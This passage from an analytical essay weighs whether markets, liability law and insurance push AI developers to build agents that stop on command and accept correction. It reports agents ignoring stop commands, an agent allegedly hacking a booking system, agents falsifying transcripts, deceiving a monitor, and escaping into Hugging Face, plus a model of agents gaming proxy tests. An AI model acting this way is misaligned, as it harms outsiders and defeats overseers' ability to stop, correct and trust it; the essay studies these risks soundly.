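where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose customers send a developer's agents 10,000 urgent stop commands a year, and extra training would reduce the share they ignore from 4% to 1%. If one ignored command in 100 causes an injury costing $500,000, the training would prevent three injuries, or $1.5 million of harm, a year. A developer that could have had the training for less than that was negligent by this test.

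The developer might be liable even if it argues that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that a developer would be liable if a user told a model to make money and it hacked into bank accounts. An ignored stop request should be easier to foresee than that, since Biyani and colleagues have published failure rates for each model.

The driver can also argue that the agent is a defective product. Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* reports that an influential 1998 guide for judges in the United States moved claims about defective designs towards weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. Under that guide, the claimant normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A rival's agent that does stop is good evidence that such a design exists. In trials by Biyani and colleagues, one model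 ignored 11.7% of stop requests on a command-line benchmark, while two others never ignored more than 0.3%.

He must still show that the alternative would probably have saved his arm. If the seller's agent ignores a share r of stop commands and the rival's ignores a smaller share r′, then the chance that the rival's agent would have obeyed a command that the seller's ignored is at least

(r − r′) / r.

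If the seller's agent has a failure rate of 11.7% and the rival's has 0.3%, the probability is 97%, well above the civil standard of "more likely than not". If the rates are 0.5% and 0.3%, it is only 40%, and the driver would need other evidence. A rival's better record is therefore most useful against the worst agents on the market, and is not enough on its own once the seller's failure rate is below twice the rival's.

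The seller could reply that failure rates on programming tasks may not carry over to conveyor belts, and that the rival's agent may also stop for fake commands or pause so often that the warehouse barely works. The seller could also say that the retailer should have fitted a red button that cuts the power. This reply exposes a weakness in the commercial argument, because the button is also the easiest alternative design for the driver to explain to a jury. In a tort claim, the driver would need to show a reasonable way of preventing the injury, which for moving machinery is often an external control. A successful lawsuit might therefore lead to safer conveyor belts without changing how anyone trains a model.

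### The law in December 2026

European law is about to become more favourable to the driver. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The driver would have to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused his injury, but he would not need to prove carelessness or find a better design. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that he has shown to be likely. The developer can usually still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it is already known that agents sometimes ignore instructions to stop.

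Agents already on the market stay under the previous directive, which dates from 1985. The EU also abandoned a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

California took a smaller step with AB 316, a law in effect since January 2026. It creates no new duty, but a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the blame.

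A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse in 2024, when Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. The best-known American cases also concern chatbots. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that American courts had most often held that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let a family pursue product claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over their teenage son's death, though the ruling did not decide whether the company was liable. Seven more families sued AI developers in November 2025, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes their lawsuits as among the earliest tests of such liability.

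Axios reports that an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. If so, the agent exceeded its scope and harmed an outsider, but few people would hire a lawyer over a missed class. A developer whose agents did this 100,000 times might never face a claim, even though the total harm would be considerable.

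### The customer's own losses

The driver's broken arm is the kind of loss that product liability exists for. The retailer's losses mostly are not.

| Loss | EU directive | US product liability |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's broken arm | Covered | Covered, if the court treats the agent as a product |
| A shopper's deleted family photographs | Covered | Uncertain, because courts may not treat data as property |
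| The retailer's deleted order history | Not covered, because the data was for professional use | Usually left to contract |
| The retailer's lost sales | Not covered | Usually left to contract |

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and they can't claim for purely financial loss. American courts reach a similar result through the "economic loss rule", which generally limits a buyer to claims under its contract when a defective product has caused it only financial loss. Product liability law would probably not cover the PocketOS deletion in either the EU or the United States.

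Contracts tend to favour the seller. Ball writes that developers offer software as is and disclaim all liability in lengthy agreements that consumers cannot negotiate. Courts threw out such disclaimers for physical products decades ago, but they have survived for software. Business agreements are often less extreme. They commonly limit what the seller owes to the past 12 months' fees and rule out claims for lost profits. If the retailer pays $1 a run, its fees are $120,000 a year. If the agent destroyed records worth $3 million, the retailer could recover at most 4% of the loss.

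This gap weakens the commercial argument less than it seems to. The retailer chose the agent and bears the loss, so it has good reason to pay for a better one next time. But it may have trouble identifying a better one, because the developer knows much more about how the agent behaves. A contract could help if the developer promised to pay the retailer, say, $50,000 for every bad run that the agent failed to stop. On the earlier figures, that would cost an average of $5,000 a month for the 99% agent and $50,000 for the 90% agent. The developer of the better agent could afford a guarantee that its rival could not, so the retailer could choose between them without testing either.

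Ball proposes a broader scheme in which AI systems acting for each side would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. Terms would be generous for routine automation and stricter for riskier work, so a florist would get better terms than a hospital. He expects developers to compete on those terms, and notes that cloud companies already promise to cover some losses from low-risk uses. In return, developers who took part would get a shield against tort claims. A commenter on his essay objected that the central question is what a careless developer owes to a stranger who has no contract with it. Ball would have the contracts provide for strangers too, but those strangers would have no say in the terms.

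Even a generous guarantee pays only for failures that the retailer can find and prove, so a developer whose agent hid its failures well could offer the same guarantee just as cheaply.

### Harm larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. The threat of those damages does not fully deter such a company, because a court can take only what it has.

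Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes an illustration by Ball. A criminal uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, at a time when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Ball concludes that a company has "little incentive" to prevent such a catastrophe if prevention is costly now. The same arithmetic applies if the damage comes from an agent that will not stop. Ball gives no probability, but suppose it is 1%. The expected harm is then

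0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion,

while the company's expected liability is at most

0.01 × $800 billion = $8 billion.

Suppose that better training would cost $10 billion and halve the risk. It would prevent $25 billion of expected harm but save the company at most $4 billion in expected damages. A company that considered only its liability would not pay for the training.

These figures change quickly. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May 2026, and by August several of its backers expected it to go public at $2 trillion or more. At $2 trillion, the company's expected liability could reach $20 billion, and the same training would roughly break even. Growth therefore makes a developer easier to deter, unless the harm its agents could do grows in proportion.

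Baker thinks "little incentive" is too strong. His example assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and that claims of $400 billion would be enough to destroy the company, because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. Expected harm is then $500 million, of which the company's share is $40 million, or 8%. But the first dollars spent on safety usually reduce risk the most. In a model that allows for this, Baker finds that the company would spend $13.3 million on safety out of self-interest, compared with $35.2 million if it had to consider everyone's losses. So it would do 38% of the ideal spending while bearing 8% of the expected harm. But it would still leave about 14 times as much risk in place as it would if it bore the full cost.

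Real managers may do worse than those in the model. Ball writes in his own essay that managers tend to put disasters on this scale aside instead of planning for them, because they are so extreme.

None of this affects the driver, because any large developer can pay for a broken arm. The ceiling matters for agents that could do enormous damage while resisting attempts to stop them, which are the agents for which corrigibility matters most.

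### Can lawsuits do most of the work?

Courts cannot collect damages from a developer after a catastrophe, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks the law can get around this limit. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes that courts make developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened.

In his example, an AI system is recruiting patients to test a risky drug. Unable to find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people, hides this from the staff, and fools a weaker AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug then injures 100 patients, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The system turned out to be misaligned in a fairly small way, but whoever deployed it could not have been sure of that beforehand. Suppose the jury decides that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The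 expected cost of that risk is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Under Weil's proposal, a developer would pay for the harm its agent did, as it does under ordinary rules, and also for the risk of worse harm that the agent's behaviour revealed. A developer whose agent had ignored a stop command or deceived its monitor could owe very large damages even if the immediate harm was slight. This would give developers a financial reason to build corrigible agents, even though customers have little reason to pay for corrigibility.

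The legal obstacles are serious, as Weil acknowledges. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the actual harm would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the harm. A state could pass a law to drop the malice requirement, but it would have more trouble getting around the constitutional limit.

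Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that tort law is useful, but would choose regulation if they could have only one. They point out that a victim has to connect her loss to a particular model, and may never learn that AI was involved. Cases take years, and most settle before a court has clarified the law. Judges sometimes consider liability for very large harms unfair and limit it. In a kind of winner's curse, the companies most eager to release models are those that most overestimate the models' safety. The threat of damages does little to deter companies that don't expect to pay them.

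Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that negligence law may discourage developers from investigating how their agents behave, including how deferential they are, because a negligence case depends on what the developer knew. For example, if a developer tested whether its agent reports faults that nobody would otherwise discover, and the results were bad, the next plaintiff's lawyer would ask for them. The researchers suggest that legislatures could require such investigations or count them as evidence of care.

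To address delay, Weil proposes legislation that sets liability rules in advance, since developers respond to the liability they expect. He also thinks regulators find the risk as hard to estimate as juries do, but have to estimate it earlier and with less evidence. He argues that no regulator can write rules that would make a very capable system safe, because nobody yet knows how to build a safe one.

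Negligence law encourages some kinds of deference more than others, because it expects developers to take precautions that are already known. Once one company has an agent that reliably stops on command, a competitor whose agent doesn't will find it harder to defend itself in court. Negligence law is therefore well suited to encouraging interruptibility, since good interruptible agents already exist. But it gives developers little reason to look for a way to make agents accept correction when nobody is watching, because a court will not blame them for failing to use a method that doesn't exist.

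Weil would instead impose strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. The developer then gains from any precaution that works, including one it has to invent. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability gives a clearer incentive to go beyond existing standards, but worry that it could discourage useful innovation. In a later article, Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence standard works better for general-purpose models, partly because it gives more weight to the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. Weil's argument is probably stronger if corrigibility is the only concern. But strict liability also depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the agent.

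Weil concedes that his approach fails if small disasters rarely come before large ones. It also fails if the cheapest way to prevent small disasters leaves large ones just as likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a defender of the proposal accepts that developers might eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the underlying danger. The suggested remedy is to make punitive damages depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to decide whether training away a model's visible failures also removes its hidden ones, and alignment researchers disagree about that.

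### Making rivals and employers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the law should make its competitors pay the rest. The proposal is modelled on the state funds through which American insurers cover the debts of an insurer that fails. The company at fault would normally pay everything it had before its competitors paid anything, so that it could not take risks at their expense.

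In the $5 trillion example, suppose the $800 billion company has three rivals worth $1 trillion each. Together the four companies could pay at most $3.8 trillion, so the industry's expected liability at a 1% risk rises from $8 billion to $38 billion. Each rival would have up to $10 billion of expected liability for a model it did not build. The true figures would be lower, since such a catastrophe would probably reduce the value of every AI company. Friedman expects companies to respond by monitoring each other, agreeing on audits and sharing alignment tools, which they may currently have too little reason to develop. Russell hoped that fear of a shared scandal would produce similar cooperation, whereas Friedman's scheme would make companies legally liable for catastrophes caused by their rivals.

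However, the scheme rewards deference only indirectly. Friedman suggests dividing the bill by each company's riskiness, estimated from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. None of these shows whether its agents stop when asked. A developer that spent heavily on corrigibility would owe the same share as an equally large rival that spent nothing, unless the formula also included results from tests of the agents.

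Other proposals borrow from agency law, which governs what people owe for the acts of those who work for them. An employer generally must pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful, and sometimes even if the employee disobeyed an instruction. If courts treated AI agents like employees, the retailer would owe the driver compensation without any argument about how the developer had trained the model.

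Making the retailer compensate shoppers in full would greatly strengthen customers' demand for safer agents, raising the 99% agent's advantage over the 90% agent from $8,100 a month back to $44,100. The retailer is also easier to identify than the developer, because the victim usually knows whose warehouse he was in. But a small business may be unable to pay damages long before a developer is, and a contract that caps the developer's liability would stop the retailer from recovering most of a large payout. Liability would then affect the developer only through lost sales, which depend on customers knowing which agents are safer.

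### What an insurer can see

Insurance could replace the small chance of a lawsuit with a regular premium. Suppose the retailer does owe shoppers $40,000 for each bad run that its agent fails to stop. The 90% agent has 12 such runs a year and the 99% agent has 1.2. An insurer that charged 30% more than it expected to pay out would charge 12 × $40,000 × 1.3 = $624,000 a year to cover the first agent and $62,400 to cover the second. The retailer would save $561,600 a year in premiums by choosing the more deferential agent, even if it didn't understand why the premiums differed.

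Insurers could also detect differences between agents that no single customer could. One retailer may see no unstopped failures in a month-long trial, but across 1,000 insured retailers the 90% agent would have about 1,000 a month and its rival about 100. An insurer that recorded which agent each customer used would soon notice the difference.

Much of the market for AI insurance has yet to develop. EconoFact, an economics publication, reports that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear extremely large losses. Many ordinary policies already cover some of the risk, but some insurers have tried to limit their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A customer whose policy has such an exclusion must bear the loss itself, so it has a reason to choose an agent carefully,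 but it can't use premiums to compare how risky different agents are.

In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI product performs worse than it did at first. A similar policy could in principle cover an agent that stops less reliably than its developer promised.

Developers may never have to deal with an outside insurer. EconoFact says Anthropic was reportedly putting some of its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement. Weil would therefore make insurance compulsory, with the required cover rising as models become more dangerous. A developer could not deploy a system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to set aside enough capital. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends compulsory cover for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some harms and larger punitive damages. Such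 a law would have to stop developers from buying the policy from their own subsidiaries, because that would remove the outside check.

Van der Merwe and colleagues are less confident in insurers. They note that insurers usually cap their payouts, and that some researchers think people exaggerate how closely insurers supervise their customers. AI Frontiers argues that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks and suggests catastrophe bonds instead. Investors in such a bond put up money in advance, earn interest on it, and lose it if a specified disaster occurs. The bond would make more money available, but investors would still have to estimate how likely the disaster was.

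A clean record helps them surprisingly little. If an agent has completed 10 million runs without a catastrophe, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in 10 million. With a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, that still allows an expected loss of

(3 / 10,000,000) × $1 trillion = $300,000

per run, far more than any customer would pay. An insurer would have to rely on judgment about how the agent works, because experience alone could not justify an affordable premium.

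Critics of the insurance idea use a parable to warn that agents might obey while they are weak and revolt once they are strong. In it, slow-witted demons in Hell enslave a man and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make millions of copies of him and his friends, with superhuman strength. When he asks how they will prevent a revolt, an old scholar says that slave traders will have to insure every slave they sell, so they will train the slaves well to keep premiums down. The scholar takes the man's own good behaviour as proof that this can be done. When the man asks whether slaves might behave well only until they are strong, the scholar beats him and considers the problem solved.

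The scholar's premiums depend on past obedience, and obeying was the best choice for a slave who could not win by resisting. An agent might likewise stop when asked because resisting has never worked. Its insurer would collect years of excellent data, lower the premium, and encourage customers to give the agent more access. The statistical estimate above has the same weakness, since it assumes that future runs will resemble past ones.

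The parable assumes that the slaves want to be free, but the same can't simply be assumed of AI agents. Most of the failures customers have reported so far look more like carelessness or excessive persistence than a desire for freedom, and an insurer could price those from experience, much as it prices car accidents. Insurers also don't have to wait for claims. Just as they can inspect a building before covering it, they could require tests that give an agent a real opportunity to resist being stopped.

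But an inspection is useful only if the evidence it produces is reliable. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, investigators found that 96 agents had falsified their transcripts to hide how they had obtained their answers. An insurer that based its premiums on such transcripts would have charged less for the agents that were better at altering them.

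## Whether competition restrains agents that pursue their own measure of success

Prices might restrain a misbehaving agent even if no customer, court or insurer found out what it was doing. An agent that uses its employer's computing power for something other than its job reduces the employer's profit. If the agent cares about that profit at all, it has some reason to do its job, and market prices affect how strong that reason is. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, uses a model of a whole economy of companies and agents to work out how far this restraint goes.

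### An agent with two goals

Suppose the retailer has an agent that improves its online shop. The agent can use its fixed computing capacity for useful work, such as speeding up the checkout, or for scoring well in the retailer's tests without improving anything. Pinter calls the second, unauthorised use "diversion". The agent values both the retailer's expected profit and its own test score, which is a proxy for good work. The retailer doesn't care about the score for its own sake. It knows what the agent values but cannot directly make the agent use its capacity as intended.

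Each extra unit of diversion adds less to the score than the one before. An agent that diverts some of its capacity therefore stops at the point where

m(X) × Πₐ = ψ / (b₀ + b).

The left side is what one more unit of useful work is worth to the agent, and the right side is what one more unit of diversion is worth.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | The capacity that one agent diverts |
| X | Total diversion by all the agents in the economy |
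| Πₐ | The extra profit from one more unit of useful work |
| m(X) | The share of that profit that the company expects to keep |
| ψ | The weight the agent puts on its proxy score |
| b₀ | A constant that sets how quickly further diversion loses its appeal (the smaller it is, the quicker) |

A company may not keep all its profit, because Pinter assumes that diversion can lead to a "common loss", which hits every company at once. For example, an agent's unauthorised actions might disrupt a system that many businesses share. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a reminder that agents can do damage outside the company that runs them. If q is the probability of a common loss and ρ is the fraction of income that survives one, then

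m = 1 − q + ρq.

The probability q rises with total diversion, but each agent is too small to affect it noticeably and takes it as given.

As a simplified example, let the marginal profit Πₐ be fixed at 0.5, with ψ = 1, b₀ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. If q is 5%, then m is 0.975 and the left side of the condition is 0.4875, so the agent diverts about 1.05 units. If Πₐ were above about 1.03, the agent could still have a goal its owner dislikes, but it would divert nothing, because even the first unit would cost more in profit than it added in score.

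### What falling wages do

In the full model, Πₐ isn't fixed. If agents everywhere divert more, companies have less useful AI work to combine with their staff's work, so they want fewer staff. Pinter assumes a fixed supply of workers, so wages fall until companies want to employ them all. Total output and profit fall. But useful AI work is now scarcer and the staff who turn it into sales are paid less, so an extra unit of that work earns more than it used to.

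In the simplified case, if Πₐ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while q stays at 5%, diversion falls from 1.05 to about 0.47. Pinter calls this effect price discipline. It limits diversion but doesn't eliminate it, since wages fell only because agents were diverting.

For prices to restrain an agent, it must also value profit and know enough about the business to weigh profit against its score. Pinter suggests that an agent might care about revenue because revenue pays for its computing. That is possible, but outcome-based training doesn't obviously produce such an agent. A model rewarded for passing tests has never had a reward that depended on anyone's wage bill. If it puts no value on profit, the left side of the condition is zero and prices don't restrain it.

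### How shared risk weakens the restraint

A common loss reduces a company's income, but an agent keeps the credit it has already earned for passing a test. A higher chance of loss therefore makes useful work worth less to the agent without changing the value of the proxy score. In the simplified case, with Πₐ back at 0.5, raising q from 5% to 40% lowers m from 0.975 to 0.8 and increases diversion from 1.05 to 1.5. The extra diversion makes a common loss even more likely.

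This feedback can give an economy two different outcomes, even with the same companies and the same agents' goals. Suppose the risk is 5% when each agent diverts 1.05 units, and 40% when each diverts 1.5. If the agents expect a 5% risk, they divert 1.05 units, which makes the risk 5%. If they expect 40%, they divert 1.5 units, which makes it 40%.

Pinter's own example lets wages adjust and has three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% and 87% of their capacity. The middle one is unstable, because a small error in what agents expect grows until they reach one of the other two. The probability of a common loss is about 14% at 3% diversion and about 99% at 87%. In this example ψ is 0.023, and raising it to just over 0.027 removes the low-diversion equilibrium. A slight worsening in agents' goals could therefore cause a sudden jump in diversion.

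The example makes the extreme assumption that a common loss destroys 99% of output. Multiple equilibria arise only if the risk is both severe and sensitive to diversion. The feedback also depends on the proxy score being safer than profit. If a common loss reduced both by the same proportion, the risk would no longer encourage diversion, though diversion would still make losses more likely.

Pinter's main results also assume that each agent acts independently, which may be wrong if many companies' agents run on copies of one model. He therefore considers a single controller that directs the agents of many companies. This controller accounts for the fact that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which encourages diversion, but also for the danger to all its clients' income, which discourages it. Putting more companies under one controller can therefore increase or reduce diversion.

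### Too much capacity, or too little

When Pinter lets companies choose how much AI capacity to install, rather than fixing the amount, they install too much. Each company correctly predicts how its own agent will behave, but treats wages and the risk of a common loss as fixed. If all companies expand together, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more of the new capacity than any company expected. This diversion also makes a common loss more likely, which costs everyone income and encourages more diversion.

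In his numerical example, the last unit of capacity reduces human welfare by 0.200 and adds back only 0.141, so welfare would be highest with about 14% less capacity than companies choose. This result applies when agents already divert something and the feedback from risk is weak enough to die down.

This effect can reverse in an economy with two products that people use together, such as software and consumer devices. When device makers install more AI capacity, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises. Useful work on software then earns more, so the agents that write software divert less.

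Pinter gives an example in which agents divert about 61% of capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. Adding a unit of capacity to the low-diversion sector lowers total diversion by 0.021 units and raises welfare, while adding one to the high-diversion sector raises total diversion by 0.634 units and lowers welfare. A small charge on AI capacity would therefore help in the high-diversion sector and do harm in the low-diversion one. Pinter tested 27 combinations of proxy weights, and expanding the low-diversion sector raised welfare in 25 of them. In 11 of those 25, total diversion rose, but the extra output was worth more than the extra risk. Expanding the two sectors no longer has opposite effects if people can easily substitute one product for the other.

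A government would need to know a great deal about each industry to use this result. But it shows that measuring how much agents misbehave is not enough to decide whether an economy has too many agents.

### When every company checks its agents

In Pinter's model, companies can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that only looks finished. Verification lowers ψ, so the proxy score attracts the agent less. Verification is closer to the external controls that customers already buy than to retraining an AI model.

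Companies may buy too much verification, even though some of the benefit goes to other people, which is a reason to expect them to buy too little. In the simplified case with q fixed at 5%, suppose a company pays for enough verification to lower ψ from 1 to 0.82. It expects diversion to fall from 1.05 units to 0.68. But if every company does the same, agents everywhere do more useful work, companies compete for staff, and wages rise. Suppose this lowers Πₐ from 0.5 to 0.45. Diversion then falls only to 0.87, so each company gets about half the reduction it paid for.

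Workers gain what owners lose from the higher wages, so the wages themselves are not a loss overall. The waste is the real resources companies spent on an improvement that partly failed to happen. If common losses were impossible, a slight cut in verification by all companies would make people better off. When common losses are possible, verification also makes them less likely, but no company takes its own contribution to this benefit into account. Whether the benefit outweighs the wage effect depends on the numbers.

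Pinter gets a clearer result when companies move a little money from capacity to verification. They have less capacity, but less of it is diverted, so useful output is initially unchanged, which puts no upward pressure on wages. Total diversion falls, and a common loss becomes less likely. As long as diversion contributes to common risk and the feedback isn't too strong, this shift raises welfare even where extra verification on its own would not. In this model, companies spend too much on running agents relative to checking them. This gives some support to people who doubt that customers will buy the right amount of control, but it doesn't justify more checking at any price.

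### Twelve answers from language models

For a rough sense of size, Pinter asked Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about an imaginary economy of 10,000 software companies over one year, and collected three answers from each. He asked how strongly agents would value the proxy score, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would remain after such a loss. Most of the models answered the first question by estimating how much agents would divert if there were no common risk.

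With the central answers, agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity, and the yearly probability of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. Each set of answers gives only one equilibrium. Common risk raises diversion by at most 0.126 percentage points.

These figures deserve very little weight. The low level of diversion mostly reflects the language models' initial guesses, and Pinter's calculation adds only the small effect of common risk. The models' answers also used different definitions of diversion. Some covered gaming tests inside one company, and others covered actions against shared systems. Pinter could not verify the exact model versions or settings that produced the answers. The 12 estimates are not independent, since the models were probably trained on much of the same text, and the models were estimating how much systems like themselves misbehave.

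The less optimistic answers vary widely. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply probabilities of common loss of about 68% and 83%. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and suggests estimating the model from data on how much capacity real agents divert.

### Which agents get copied

Pinter's agents waste capacity, but nobody in the model tells them to stop, so they never have occasion to refuse. His results therefore apply most directly to agents that make work look finished, like those Greenblatt described, and provide little evidence about interruptibility. An agent might use all its capacity for useful work and still resist a shutdown, especially if the shutdown would reduce the profit it values.

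The model also holds the agent's goals fixed. A company can make the proxy score less attractive to the agent by paying for verification, but it can't switch to a developer whose agents care less about the score. The model shows how prices change agents' behaviour, while the commercial argument is about which agents developers build and sell. Pinter leaves the choice between competing providers to future research, but thinks the ability to switch could be another source of discipline. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also list the effect of competition on the kinds of agents developers train as an open question for economists. They add that an agent's value to one buyer may depend on which agents other buyers have. For example, a deferential agent might do badly when it bargains with a pushier one.

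*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) also models selection between agents with different goals. In its economy, machines produce both goods for people and new machines, and each new machine runs a copy of its maker's software. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and spends the rest of its effort on goods. Occasionally a copying error creates a machine that makes slightly more than one replacement. Companies can still limit how much any machine produces, because they control its electricity.

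If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, machines with these errors fall in price, companies give them less electricity, and they die out. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others and take over. Between these extremes, buyers see a noisy signal of how many other machines each machine has produced. Ely and Szentes prove that any noise, however slight, leaves only one stable outcome, in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

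The result depends on very small deviations from the efficient design. As the deviation shrinks, the machine gains less from it, but the market penalty shrinks much faster. As an invented example, suppose a machine that makes a fraction d too many copies gains d in growth and loses 100 × d² through lower prices. At d = 10%, it gains 0.1 and loses 1, so it dies out. At d = 0.1%, it gains 0.001 and loses 0.0001, so it spreads. More accurate monitoring would raise the 100, but a machine with a small enough deviation would still gain more than it lost.

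This is a much more pessimistic version of the argument that customers reward only what they can see. In the earlier examples, better monitoring restored some of the commercial pressure on developers. Here, even nearly perfect monitoring fails completely in the long run, because the machines copy themselves, errors included, and nobody can edit their software. A developer, however, can compare a new model with the previous one, retrain it or withdraw it. Ely and Szentes compare their machines to the present-day use of AI in training AI, but people still choose which models to release.

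*The Selfish Machine* makes a similar objection to evolutionary arguments about AI. If people choose AI systems for traits such as docility and obedience, even ruthless competition between those systems need not favour selfish ones. The paper compares them to domestic animals, whose breeders decide which traits to pass on. It accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. But while people do the choosing, the outcome depends on which traits they select for and how well they can recognise them.

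In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) assumes that people have already lost control of AI agents and asks whether the agents could restrain one another. He simulates a farming economy of agents that run on a language model and follow short written constitutions. Some grow hops and others barley, and they must trade to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expanding its farm. Agents revise their constitutions after every round, and those that expand faster leave more copies.

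Agents whose constitutions only require them to share soon disappear, because selfish agents expand faster. Agents that also refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't share last longer. Stricter agents, which trade only with those as strict as themselves, also last longer, but they collapse abruptly once selfish agents gain a large enough foothold, because they then refuse most possible trades. Pragmatic agents last longest. They share, and shun those that don't, only while enough others do the same. Chassang thinks companies may likewise preserve costly principles better by relaxing them when conditions are bad than by sticking to them until competitors drive the companies out of the market.

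The pragmatic strategy requires agents to read one another's constitutions accurately before trading, but a retailer has no comparable way to read what a model learned in training.

Both selection models also assume that whatever has the trait people want grows more slowly as a result. That need not be true of stopping on command, since a developer whose agents stop when told to may win customers and so deploy more copies. It is more likely to be true of candid reporting, which can make an agent look worse than its rivals.

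## Deployment settings in which commercial pressure fails

The commercial argument is strongest for ordinary office use. It depends on a customer who can refuse to buy, notices failures, bears the losses, loses less when a faulty agent stops than when it carries on, and wants the same kind of stopping that wider safety requires. But AI developers, armies and trading firms also use agents, and each fails to meet at least one of these five conditions.

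### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a new model for its own research without selling it. No customer can then refuse to buy it, so the first condition fails completely.

Commercial pressure may soon fail for the most capable models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. One suggestion is to give outsiders access only through products in fields such as science and mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A customer who buys only a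 proof or a drug design never needs to tell the agent to stop, and so has no reason to pay for one that would.

Keeping dangerous models from the public is a reasonable precaution, but it would also remove commercial pressure from the models for which corrigibility matters most. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI suggests that having customers can make a large difference to the safeguards a company applies. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company never intended to release the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's products include standing instructions, a reviewer that checks risky actions, and other safeguards, but the company had not applied these to the internal tests. It later found that using the public product's instructions and software could make a model more than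 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during such tests. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning during much of its training and internal programming, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

Some of this gap was deliberate, because the tests were meant to measure how well the models could hack. Still, the model with no customers had much weaker protection than the models with millions of customers.

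A developer also uses its own agents, and they harm it when they disobey. OpenAI's agents caused an outage in a service that its research depended on, and later gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI locked away the model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company describes the cost and delay as significant.

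In some ways a developer is a better customer than the retailer, because it can read the agent's reasoning and change how it trains the next model. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and says it is now expanding training rewards for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken. None of the customer complaints described earlier led so visibly to a change in training.

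But this pressure depends on developers paying attention to warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent get forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating with one another. A retailer that ignored such a warning could lose customers to a more careful shop, whereas a developer may gain a few weeks on its competitors if nothing goes wrong.

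### Harm to people outside the sale

OpenAI says the July incident did not affect its paying customers' data or the products they used, so a customer who cared only about its own losses had no reason to change supplier. The third condition requires the loss to fall on the customer or return to the developer, and much of the loss from this incident initially did neither.

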